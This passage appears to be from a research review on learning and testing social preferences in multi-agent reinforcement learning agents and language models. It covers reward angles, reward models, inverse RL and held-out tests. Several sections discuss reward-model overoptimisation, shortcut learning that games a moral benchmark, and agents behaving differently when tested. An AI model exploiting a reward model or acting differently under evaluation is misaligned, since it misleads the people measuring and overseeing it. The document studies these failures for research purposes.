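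$$ \theta(\vec{R}) = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

where $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents. Equal rewards give an angle of 45°. An agent with a target of 75° wants the others to earn about 3.7 times as much as it does on average, and an agent with a target of 90° wants them to have everything.

The agents trained in populations of 30, with five drawn at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations all the agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average.

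| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

An equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same. The populations of pure altruists scored low because most agents worked for the others while a few collected the apples, contrary to their own target. All 30 agents had the same reward function but learned opposite roles, so an observer could not have predicted a given agent's role from the function.

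McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations produce more "generalized" policies, but they base this on the median reward the agents earned within their own population. They also picked one successful mixed population per game and recorded 100 further episodes. Agents with higher target reward angles left more endangered apples uneaten in HarvestPatch and cleaned more of the river in Cleanup. A target 10° higher was associated with an observed reward angle about 15° higher in HarvestPatch and 21° higher in Cleanup, though the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied. The preference clearly shaped behaviour, but every partner came from the same 30 agents, and all agents played the game they had trained on.

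### Unfamiliar partners

*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* contains a real test with strangers. The researchers used a simpler social reward, a weighted sum:

$$\hat{r}_i = r_i\cos\theta + \bar{r}_{-i}\sin\theta$$

An agent at 0° cares only about its own reward, one at 45° weighs both equally, and one at a negative angle gains when others lose. Three of the games have two players, who collect green (cooperative) and red (selfish) tokens before they meet. The share of green tokens a player holds is the probability that it cooperates, and the payoffs to a player are:

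| Game | Both cooperate | It cooperates, partner defects | It defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In the fourth game, five players eat mushrooms, some of which reward the eater while others reward everyone or only the other players.

For each two-player game, the researchers trained four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. The mushroom game had a fifth agent, at 90°. They then froze these agents and trained a new one to earn as much reward as possible with them as partners. Finally, they froze the new agent and tested it with co-players it had not encountered, from the Melting Pot 2.0 benchmark suite. In the two-player games, some co-players always cooperate or always defect. Others copy their partner's last choice (tit-for-tat), or cooperate until their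 partner defects and then defect for the rest of the episode.

The agent in this test was selfish (it had no social term), and only its training partners had social preferences. The test therefore shows whether training with varied partners helps a selfish agent deal with strangers, not whether a social preference persists among strangers.

| Game | Trained with mixed SVO partners | Trained with selfish partners | Ordinary selfish agent | Trained on the test partners |
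|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.988 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.958 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 | 1.000 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 | 0.900 |

In each test scenario, the best of the compared agents scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Agents trained with mixed partners scored higher than those trained with selfish partners by 0.02 in the stag hunt and by less than 0.01 in the mushroom game, but lower in the other two games. Adding earlier, less skilled versions of the partners to the training raised the mushroom scores a lot, but with this change selfish partners gave better results than mixed ones in all four games. The scores are averages of three training runs, reported without margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

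The stag hunt result at least has a plausible explanation. Selfish agents learn to defect in this game, so an agent that trains with them learns to defect too. An agent that trains with mixed partners meets both cooperators and defectors, and learns to match what each partner does.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every agent learned to defect against everyone. The mixed partners either always cooperated or always defected, and defecting earns more against both. But six of the ten test partners react to what the agent does. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 5 points in the first meeting and 1 point in each later one, while constant cooperation earns 3 points in every meeting.

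A wider range of angles would probably not have helped. In a single meeting, an agent with this reward should cooperate with a cooperator if its angle is above about 34°, and with a defector if its angle is above about 14°. Agents above 34° should therefore always cooperate, those below 14° should always defect, and those in between should do the opposite of tit-for-tat, because their cooperation helps a defector more than it helps a cooperator. No angle rewards an agent for both returning cooperation and punishing defection. Agents could still learn to do this for the sake of later meetings, but the ones in this study did not. Training with partners that explicitly prefer reciprocity would prepare agents better for these strangers.

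The agents with social preferences could have taken the same test. At 60°, an agent should give up a point of its own whenever its partner gains more than about 0.58 points. If it did so with its training partners but not with strangers, its preference would not have generalized. Its total reward would not show this, because following a generous preference can itself lower an agent's reward.

### Estimating what others receive

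All of these agents learn from others' rewards, which are available in a simulation but usually not in the real world. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes the need for access to those rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies the same model to what it sees the others do. An agent that has learned that eating an apple earns 1 point predicts that another agent earns 1 point when it sees that agent eat one.

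The social term then uses these estimates in place of the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues tried adding the term to the agent's reward, and also using the estimates only to adjust how strongly training reinforces each action. They compared several social terms, including inequity aversion and a simple benevolent term that grows with the others' average reward. In their version of Cleanup with five agents, the results were:

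| Social term | Source of others' rewards | Total reward | Reward of the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolence | True | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolence | Estimated, adjusting reinforcement | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion | True | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimated, added to reward | 1,353 | 252 |

Inequity aversion worked better with estimated rewards than with true ones. But the version with estimates also credits each agent with what it can expect to earn soon, so an agent that has just cleaned the river does not look poor. The agents with true rewards lacked this look-ahead, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using estimates. In Commons Harvest, a seven-player relative of Harvest, however, true rewards led to higher totals, up to 744 compared with 416 for the best agents that used estimates.

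Mohamed and colleagues report all of these results on "held-out seeds". They chose the settings using three random starting points, then trained new agents from scratch with eight others. This tests whether the training recipe works again or the settings had just worked by luck. It doesn't test how a trained agent behaves with new partners or in a new game.

The researchers also changed the conditions, but retrained the agents each time. When agents could see only part of the map, the inequity-averse agents that estimated others' rewards and used look-ahead earned nothing in Cleanup, unless they also had a memory. Their estimates were still accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. The look-ahead, which had made inequity aversion work in another version of the game, caused the collapse, since adding it to agents that knew the true rewards reduced their total from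 573 to zero.

In another variation, two of the five agents received 2 points per apple. The researchers kept the old settings, so this was at least a held-out test of those. The poorest agent was again better off when inequity-averse agents used estimated rewards than when they used true rewards (224 compared with 117). But none of the methods compensated for the difference in apple value. The two favoured agents ate about as many apples as the others and received about twice the reward, even when all agents knew the true rewards. Inequity aversion should discourage this outcome, but the penalty for being ahead may have been too weak to outweigh the loss of an apple.

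The right penalty size also varied between games. For agents with true rewards, the tuned β was 1 in Escape Room, where an episode lasts at most five steps, and 0.03 in Cleanup with three or seven agents, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Because the penalty recurs at every step, the same β can have a far larger effect in a long game.

### Moral rewards for language models

Researchers can train language models in much the same way. In Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi's *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), each prompt describes the state of a game such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and the model answers with an action. The researchers compared several reward functions, including utilitarian and deontological ones. A utilitarian reward depends on the consequences for everyone, for example the sum of both players' payoffs. A deontological reward depends on whether the agent followed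 a norm, such as not defecting against someone who has cooperated.

An and Du (2026) report in *MoralReason* that the trained model also applied its moral framework in similar games. They object that the training was long and that the test games were too similar to the training games to prove that the model had generalised.

The strength of the evidence from a new matrix game depends on its payoffs. For each of the three sets of payoffs given earlier, the table below lists the best reply to a partner who cooperates, followed by the best reply to one who defects. The norm-based reward is the agent's own payoff minus a fine of 3 for defecting against a cooperator.

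| Reward | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defect, defect | Cooperate, defect | Defect, cooperate |
| Sum of both payoffs | Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate, defect | Defect, cooperate |
| Own payoff minus fine | Cooperate, defect | Cooperate, defect | Cooperate, cooperate |

Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma always maximises the sum of both players' rewards, so an agent trained there to maximise that sum could learn either to value it or simply to cooperate. Chicken can distinguish the two, because defecting against a cooperating partner raises the sum from 6 to 7. A utilitarian agent should then defect, while an agent with a habit of cooperating will not. A high rate of cooperation in Chicken would therefore be evidence against a utilitarian preference, even though it looks like successful moral training.

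Testing an agent's motives takes more than one game. Utilitarian and selfish agents have the same best replies in Chicken and the stag hunt, so only the prisoner's dilemma distinguishes them. These are the best replies for a single round. In an iterated game, the effect of a choice on later rounds can change the best reply, so a test would also need to hold the partner's behaviour fixed.

An and Du moved from games to moral dilemmas described in words, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. They had Claude Sonnet 4 choose between each dilemma's two options by utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical reasoning, the last of which means judging an action by what it shows about one's character. They used these choices as the right answers.

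An and Du started with 680 dilemmas and kept 171 on which the three frameworks did not all agree. For each framework, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 119 of these dilemmas and tested it on another 50. The training method samples several answers to a dilemma and reinforces those that score higher than the rest. A choice that matched the framework scored 3 points, and a wrong choice lost 1. The model could score up to 2 more points by using words typical of the framework, but a wrong choice that used these words still scored lower than a right one.

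| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained as a utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained as a deontologist | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training toward virtue ethics brought no improvement. The other two gains look huge, but the scores are not shares of choices. An and Du first calculate how often the model's choices match each framework, $s^f$, and then convert these shares with

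$$\tilde{s}^f = \frac{e^{s^f/\tau}}{\sum_{f'} e^{s^{f'}/\tau}}$$

A small τ magnifies the differences. With τ = 0.1, shares of 60%, 50% and 50% become scores of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. An and Du also report the best score each model reached on the 50 test dilemmas during training. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then got worse, so using the test data to pick its peak makes the result look better than it would on new dilemmas.

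The utilitarian model may also have learned a shortcut, which is to choose the second option. An and Du report that the first option matches deontology in 74.7% of dilemmas and utilitarianism in only 58.5%. This gap can come only from dilemmas on which the frameworks disagree, about a quarter of the total. If these shares hold for the whole dataset, the second option is the utilitarian answer in at least 64% of the disagreements, and a model that always chose it would get a utilitarian score of about 0.85 or higher. An equivalent shortcut does not explain the deontological result, because always choosing the first option would have raised the virtue score above the utilitarian one. Swapping the options in the test would show whether the utilitarian model depends on their order.

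An and Du call their test out-of-distribution, but the 50 dilemmas come from the same dataset as the training dilemmas and share their format and source of right answers. The test resembles one on new payoffs in the same game more than one in a new game. Their objection to the matrix-game tests therefore applies to their own test. A test further from the training data would put the utilitarian model in a prisoner's dilemma, where nobody has labelled the options as utilitarian or not, and check whether it maximises the sum of the payoffs.

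### What remains after training

The social term affects the agent only during training. A developer could delete the term afterward, and the frozen policy would make the same choices. If two policies earn the same reward with the training partners, training does not favor the one that would also follow the social term elsewhere.

Suppose an agent in Cleanup has a target of 90° and spends its time cleaning. It may clean so that the others can eat, or it may only have learned to walk to the river whenever the water looks dirty. To distinguish the two, a researcher could wall off the orchard so that clean water no longer helps anyone. An agent that pursues the others' reward should stop cleaning, perhaps after noticing that no one benefits, while an agent that has only learned the habit should keep cleaning.

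The habit may also depend on an agent's partners. In the populations of pure altruists that McKee and colleagues trained, a few agents could collect apples because the rest cleaned the river. The researchers note that agents with shared rewards keep to such specialised roles even when the group changes radically. If someone put five of the collectors together, the river would probably fill with pollution and the apples would stop growing. Someone who knew only their reward functions, which all favour the others, would expect all five to clean.

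Letting the agents continue to learn in the new group would instead test whether the reward function can produce cooperation under the new conditions. The agents might well start cleaning again, which would show that it can. Mohamed and colleagues provide this kind of evidence by retraining their agents for each change. It helps a developer who can retrain an agent before every deployment, but not one who has to predict what a finished agent will do.

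A frozen policy can also fail for reasons unrelated to its preferences. An agent that has never seen a wall in the orchard may wander aimlessly, and a researcher could mistake this for a lack of concern for others. One check is to run a selfish agent with the same training on the new map. If the selfish agent still finds and eats the apples it can reach, the map is probably not the problem, and a change in how the other agent treats its partners is stronger evidence about its preferences.

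## Reward models and allocation rules learned from people

The agents in the previous section maximised social terms that researchers had written by hand. Researchers can also learn these terms from people, by asking which of two outcomes they prefer or by observing how they play. Errors in a utility function do limited harm when it is only used to predict choices, because people go on choosing as they like. When a system maximises the function, the errors affect what people get.

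### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model is a learned function that gives each outcome a score. Developers mostly use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training language models to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The same steps would work with divisions of money in place of answers.

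The usual choice rule, as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, explain, is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)}}$$

Here $x$ is the question or situation, $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two outcomes, and $R$ is the score. This is the logit rule with choice noise λ fixed at 1, so people who choose very consistently end up with widely spaced scores. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the same as maximising the likelihood:

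$$L = -\sum \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

If the model scores an equal split at 3 and an unequal one at 1, it predicts an 88% probability that a person will prefer the equal split. The comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if she does and 2.13 if she doesn't. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores. The scores can therefore show whether people would prefer one outcome to another, but not whether either is good.

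### Inferring a reward from play

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward that would make that behaviour likely.

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public goods games. They divided a player's contribution, $a$, and the average contribution of the others, $s$, into five levels each. A reward function is then a table of 25 numbers, one for each combination. The value of a contribution is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best choice in the next round:

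$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The algorithm searches for the rewards that make the observed contributions most likely. Hausladen and colleagues also let each player switch between reward tables, which they call intentions. They settled on two tables, one cooperative and one defecting.

To choose the number of intentions, they fitted the model to part of the data and scored it on the rest. Adding a second intention raised the log-likelihood on the test data by 0.66, a third by 0.31, and a fourth and fifth by 0.19 each. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and should be low, rose with every addition. The test score was best with five intentions, the most they tried, while the criterion was best with one. Neither measure was best with two, but two is a reasonable compromise because adding the second intention brought the largest gain in log-likelihood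 and the smallest rise in the criterion.

Hausladen and colleagues also sorted players into six groups by the pattern of their contributions over time and fitted the model to each group separately. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. In the ten-round games, the average test log-likelihood was −0.24 for persistent free riders and −0.72 for "switchers", who often change intention. If these are averages per decision, as their size suggests, the model typically gave the observed contribution level a probability of 79% for free riders and 49% for switchers, compared with 20% for guessing.

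These figures somewhat overstate how well the models predict. The researchers sorted players by their whole record before the cross-validation, so the model that predicts a held-out free rider already reflects that she contributed little throughout. Always predicting the lowest level would also do well for free riders.

Switchers make up 21.4% of all participants. In the ten-round games, they have a roughly 50% chance of changing intention each round, which Hausladen and colleagues interpret as continuous experimentation. But at 50%, the current intention doesn't help predict the next one, so a player who switched at random could look much the same.

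The study does not test the rewards in another game, and they would be hard to transfer. They are assigned to contribution levels, not payoffs, so they do not predict behaviour in a trust game, or even in the same game with a different multiplier. They also depend on an assumed discount factor of 0.99, whereas Abels and colleagues estimated planning together with preferences. A system that maximised these rewards could imitate the players, but the rewards would give it little guidance if the rules changed.

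### Held-out judgements of fairness

Few recent studies appear to test reward models on held-out judgements about fairness. The closest, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), tests language models instead. It uses the answers of 150 people who each considered ten divisions of treasure among four pirates. Some people said whether their own share was acceptable, and others said whether they would swap it with another pirate's. Each language model answered the same 1,500 questions.

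The seven main models gave the same answer as the person in 55% to 67% of cases. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, reached 61%, below the much smaller Phi-4. No model could reach 100%, because people who saw the same question often disagreed. The models matched the most common human answer in 60% to 82% of cases. However, only about four people answered each distinct question, so the most common answer is uncertain.

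The models agreed with people most on very small and very large shares, where people also agreed with one another. They did worse on contested cases, where a decision aid would be most useful. Most models were stricter than people about what counts as an acceptable share. Most also never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, though a substantial fraction of people did.

Han and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on the human judgements. Phi-4 improved on the questions about acceptability, but mainly by giving the most common answer without distinguishing fair from unfair divisions. Gemma 3's accuracy fell by more than 40% on the questions about swapping. Han and colleagues think these results occurred because the dataset is too small, and do not blame fine-tuning in general.

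More data would solve only part of the problem, because a system that maximises a score can still disregard what a minority prefers. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a perfectly fitted reward model scores A higher by 0.41. That difference correctly reflects the disagreement, but a system that maximises the score chooses A every time.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a system sets the pay gap between two workers, and larger gaps bring larger total earnings. People compare schemes with gaps of up to 20 coins. Their judgements follow the function $g/10 - g^2/400$, where $g$ is the gap, so they welcome some inequality because it raises the total, but increasingly object as the gap grows. The reward model has learned a straight line, $g/20$.

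| Gap in coins | Score implied by people's judgements | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | −15 | 5 |

For gaps of up to 20, the two functions rank every pair of schemes the same way, and the predicted choice shares are off by at most about 6 percentage points. The reward model would therefore pass almost any test on held-out comparisons from that range. But a system that can choose any gap up to 100 chooses 100. The reward model predicts that 99% of people would prefer this to equal pay, when almost nobody would.

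The held-out comparisons could not reveal the error because they came from the same range as the training data. Optimisation selects whatever scores highest, which is often unlike anything people have judged.

Maximising a score also selects for random errors. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes this as the regressional Goodhart effect, in which the learned score equals the true score plus independent noise. The paper concludes that accuracy alone can fail to show how much optimisation will exploit a reward model. If 16 options are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the option with the highest score will on average look about 1.8 points better than it is. If some options are worse but have noisier scores, the system will often choose one of those.

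Developers usually limit the damage by penalising the system for moving away from its original behaviour. In simplified notation, the system maximises

$$R(x,y) - k\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities of an answer before and after training, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with a 60–40 split, suppose the system initially chooses A and B equally often. With $k = 1$, the best policy chooses A 60% of the time, and with $k = 0.1$, 98% of the time. A strong penalty preserves the disagreement and keeps the system close to outcomes people have judged, but it also limits how much the system can improve.

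### Retraining on fresh comparisons

The other remedy is to show people what the optimised system produces, add their judgements to the data and train again. In the pay example, people would reject the gap of 100, so the reward model would have to change. A straight line fitted to the old and new comparisons would probably overcorrect and favour equal pay, but a curve could peak at the gap of 20 that people like best.

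Wolf and colleagues tested this remedy over four rounds. Since human judgements are expensive, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. Smaller reward models learned from its choices between answers to 1,000 instructions per round, and a 410-million-parameter language model then learned to maximise the smaller models' scores. Scoring the results with the large model at every stage showed whether the answers were really improving by its standards.

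In the first round, they improved and then collapsed. Once the language model's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats, the large model's average score fell below zero. By the fourth round, this no longer happened with any method of combining old and new comparisons, as long as the language model restarted from its original state each round. Keeping all the comparisons worked best. Language models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from the bad behavior they had learned in it.

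Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The experiment is good evidence that fresh comparisons help, but the judge was a fixed model and the task was following instructions. People may change their minds between rounds or disagree about fairness, which would make the target harder to learn.

### A redistribution rule put to the vote

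*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) had already used a similar loop with people. In the public goods game, four players contribute to a pot over ten rounds. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and a rule divides it among the players. One player receives 10 coins per round, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10.

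Koster and colleagues trained neural networks on data from about 4,000 earlier participants to imitate how people contribute. They evaluated these simulated players on the contributions of 384 new people, but also used those data to choose the networks' settings, so this was not a fully independent test. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that would win the most votes from the simulated players. Finally, new groups of people played under the learned rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play again for money.

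| Rival | How it divides the pot | Share voting for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% of 776 votes |
| Libertarian | By amount contributed | 60.8% of 740 votes |
| Liberal egalitarian | By share of endowment contributed | 54.5% of 1,744 votes |
| Rule trained on simulated selfish players | Mostly to the three poorer players when endowments are unequal | 57.2% of 736 people |
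| Trained human referees | At their discretion | 63.3% of 244 people |

The learned rule mostly rewards players for the share of their endowment that they contribute, but returns almost nothing to those who contribute less than about half. It did not beat the liberal egalitarian rule under the most unequal endowments, where it received 47.4% of the votes, which is not reliably different from half.

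The comparison with the rule trained on selfish players shows that optimising against a poor model of people can lead to worse outcomes. That rule neglected the richer player, who soon stopped contributing, and even the poorer players ended up with less. Both rules had been optimised to win simulated votes, so only real people's votes could show which simulation was better. When players had equal endowments, the two rules did about equally well.

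The result is weaker evidence about social preferences than it may seem, because the simulated voters favoured whichever rule paid them more relative to their own endowment, regardless of what others received. Koster and colleagues chose this voting model because it predicted real votes best in their pilot studies. Later models of real votes that included inequality or other players' payoffs also fitted less well. The learned rule helps poorer players, but it could have won without anyone valuing equality, because poorer players have three of the four votes and the richer player's contributions enlarge the pot for everyone.

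The held-out test covers new people and some new endowments in the same game. The training data included games under earlier versions of the learned rule, so the simulated players could be fitted to how people respond to the kind of rule that optimisation produces. The final votes cannot show how much these games helped.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) followed up with *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, which used a repeated trust game with a shared resource. They again trained an allocation rule on simulated players and tested it on people, but maximised the players' total return instead of their votes. According to the preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), people earned more under this rule than under the baseline rules. It was more generous when resources were plentiful and temporarily gave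 less to players who had kept too much. The researchers derived a simpler rule from it that performed similarly and was more popular. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews related work on auctions and taxes.

### Statements for groups that disagree

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, learned individual preferences and then combined them. Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model then wrote possible consensus statements, having been fine-tuned on statements that people had rated as high quality. The study had 3,211 participants, of whom 1,524 took part in collecting the training data.

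Each person in the training groups rated six statements for agreement. Bakker and colleagues turned these ratings into up to 15 pairwise comparisons and fitted a reward model with the usual cross-entropy loss. The reward model receives one person's written opinion as well as the question and the statement, so it can give the same statement different scores for different people. This avoids the problem of a single score for everyone, but the scores still have to be combined to choose one statement. For this, the researchers used a social welfare function:

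$$W_\eta = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i^{\,1-\eta}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\eta}}$$

Here $u_i$ is person *i*'s predicted agreement, and η (their symbol is α) sets how much priority to give to those who agree least. At η = 0 the function is the average, and as η grows it approaches the lowest score in the group. Suppose one statement has scores of 6, 6 and 1 and another has 4 for everyone. The first ranks higher by average, and the second ranks higher by lowest score.

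Bakker and colleagues' system wrote 16 statements for each group and chose the one with the highest average predicted agreement. They tested it with new people on questions they had kept out of training, including 302 questions on topics absent from the training data.

| Comparison | New questions, familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Average statement preferred to average opinion of the other members | 78% | 76% |
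| Best statement preferred to best opinion of the other members | 65% | 59.5% |

People judged the statements the system selected, so this test includes the effect of optimisation, which accuracy on held-out pairs does not. The optimisation was weak, because choosing the best of 16 can make a statement at most 16 times as likely as before. The distribution of statements can therefore diverge from the original by at most 2.8 nats, far below the 200 at which Wolf and colleagues saw a collapse.

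Most of the improvement, though, came from fine-tuning the language model rather than from the learned preferences. In a regression on the agreement ratings, fine-tuning had an effect of 0.40 compared with prompting the model with examples, while choosing among statements with the reward model added 0.12. Both effects were statistically significant. The statements did reflect particular opinions, since people whose opinions the researchers had secretly left out agreed about half a point less on the seven-point scale.

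The choice of welfare function did not reliably change either the average or the lowest agreement in a group. Bakker and colleagues note that maximising the average had already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters. The study supports predicting individual agreement on new topics, but gives no reason to prefer one way of weighing people against another. Comparing the welfare functions would require candidate statements that they rank differently, such as the two in the example above.

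The researchers also chose η themselves. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) study how to learn such a function from a policymaker's past decisions. The policymaker compares pairs of options, each described by how much every member of the group benefits, and judges which is better for the group as a whole. They prove that these comparisons are enough to learn the function, even if the judgements are noisy, and that the number needed grows at a manageable (polynomial) rate. The proof assumes that the policymaker's judgements follow a function of this family. Testing that assumption for a real policymaker would require decisions that were not used to fit the function.

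## What a passed held-out test can and cannot show

Suppose a developer fits a Fehr–Schmidt utility function to an agent's choices in a few games, and the function then predicts the agent's choices in other games well. She could draw three conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

- *Prediction.* The function predicts the agent's choices in games like the ones tested.
- *Stability.* The agent keeps choosing this way when the wording, the stakes, the partner or the model version changes.
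- *Value.* The agent chooses this way because it cares about fairness, and it would look for fair outcomes in situations that nobody has tested.

Passing a held-out test directly supports only the claim that the learned preferences predict the agent's choices. To conclude that the agent actually holds those preferences, a researcher has to assume that no other motive explains the choices equally well, and that the choices reflect what the agent wants and not its mistakes. She also has to assume that the tested games resemble the ones that matter, that the agent was not repeating remembered answers or behaving differently because it was being tested, and that it will stay the same once deployed.

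### Different motives, same choices

An inequity-averse agent with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6 and an agent that maximises the total payoff both prefer (50, 50) to (70, 10), where the agent's own payoff is listed first. The inequity-averse agent values the unequal option at 70 − 0.6 × 60 = 34, compared with 50 for the equal one, and the other agent prefers a total of 100 to a total of 80. The Fehr–Schmidt function could therefore pass any number of tests made up of such items even if the agent cared only about the total.

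A choice between (50, 50) and (60, 100) separates the two agents. The inequity-averse agent values the second option at 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40, so it prefers the equal split, while the total-maximiser prefers the second option because it totals 160. If both follow the logit rule with λ = 10, they choose (50, 50) over (70, 10) with probabilities of 83% and 88%, so that choice is very little evidence for either model. They choose (50, 50) over (60, 100) with probabilities of 73% and 0.25%, so observing that choice once favours inequity aversion by about 300 to 1.

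Testing against other rivals requires different items. The table also includes an agent that maximises the lowest payoff, a selfish agent, and one that follows the rule "always pick the equal split".

| Options | Inequity-averse | Total payoff | Lowest payoff | Own payoff | Always equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) or (70, 10) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | (70, 10) | (50, 50) |
| (50, 50) or (60, 100) | (50, 50) | (60, 100) | (60, 100) | (60, 100) | (50, 50) |
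| (50, 50) or (80, 100) | (80, 100) | (80, 100) | (80, 100) | (80, 100) | (50, 50) |
| (60, 60) or (50, 100) | (60, 60) | (50, 100) | (60, 60) | (60, 60) | (60, 60) |

No two columns are the same, so four items are enough to tell these five agents apart if their choices are nearly noiseless. A thousand items like the first would rule out only the selfish agent.

Sometimes only a new game can distinguish between two sets of preferences. The two people described earlier make identical choices in two-player games, although one has α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and a concern γ = 0.1 for the total, and the other has α = β = 1/3 and no such concern. In three-player games, the first person behaves like someone with α = 0.23, β = 0.38 and no concern for the total, because the total now includes a third payoff. The second person's parameters stay at 1/3, so a three-player test can distinguish between the two people.

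As with any scientific theory, there will always be rival explanations that nobody has thought of. This is a weak objection to a fitted model that has predicted choices better than every plausible rival on items chosen to expose its errors. But most of the tests described so far compared the fitted model with random guessing or an untuned language model, not with another motive, so the objection to them is strong.

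### Preferences or mistakes

The table assumes that each agent chooses what it prefers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function *R*, which scores outcomes, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, π = *p*(*R*).

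For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Suppose a responder rejects an offer of 20 out of 100. She may dislike inequality and choose well, love inequality and always choose the option she likes least, or want nothing and have a planner that outputs "reject" regardless of the rewards. The first two accounts give the same policy because, if −*p* is the planner that does the opposite of what *p* would do, −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy as *p* applied to *R*. All three accounts agree on every choice in every game, so further held-out tests cannot separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly.

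Armstrong and Mindermann show that the odd accounts are among the simplest, even though they look needlessly complicated. The paper measures an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account has to reproduce the policy, and a program that does so needs only a few more lines to specify that she wants nothing. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes two minus signs. A sensible account also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy does not contain this information, but they support this step with examples, not a proof.

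This matters for prediction only if the planner changes, as when the agent gets better at planning. Suppose a language model gives away half in a dictator game. If it cares about equality, more time to reason should leave the gift unchanged. If it is selfish but has confused the game with an ultimatum game, as Phi 4's explanation in Cook and colleagues' study suggests, more reasoning should reduce the gift to zero. The two accounts would also give very different goals to a system built to maximise the inferred reward.

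Researchers get past this problem by adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are plausible. One is the logit rule, which always gives better options higher probabilities because λ is positive, and so excludes the woman who picks what she likes least. Another is the prior that Abels and colleagues use, which favours farsighted, consistent play. Such assumptions make a usable estimate of the preferences possible, but a wrong assumption can still make shortsightedness look like selfishness.

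People regularly infer one another's preferences from behaviour, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. It is much less clear that these assumptions suit a language model, which can solve hard mathematical problems and still change its answer when someone swaps the order of two options.

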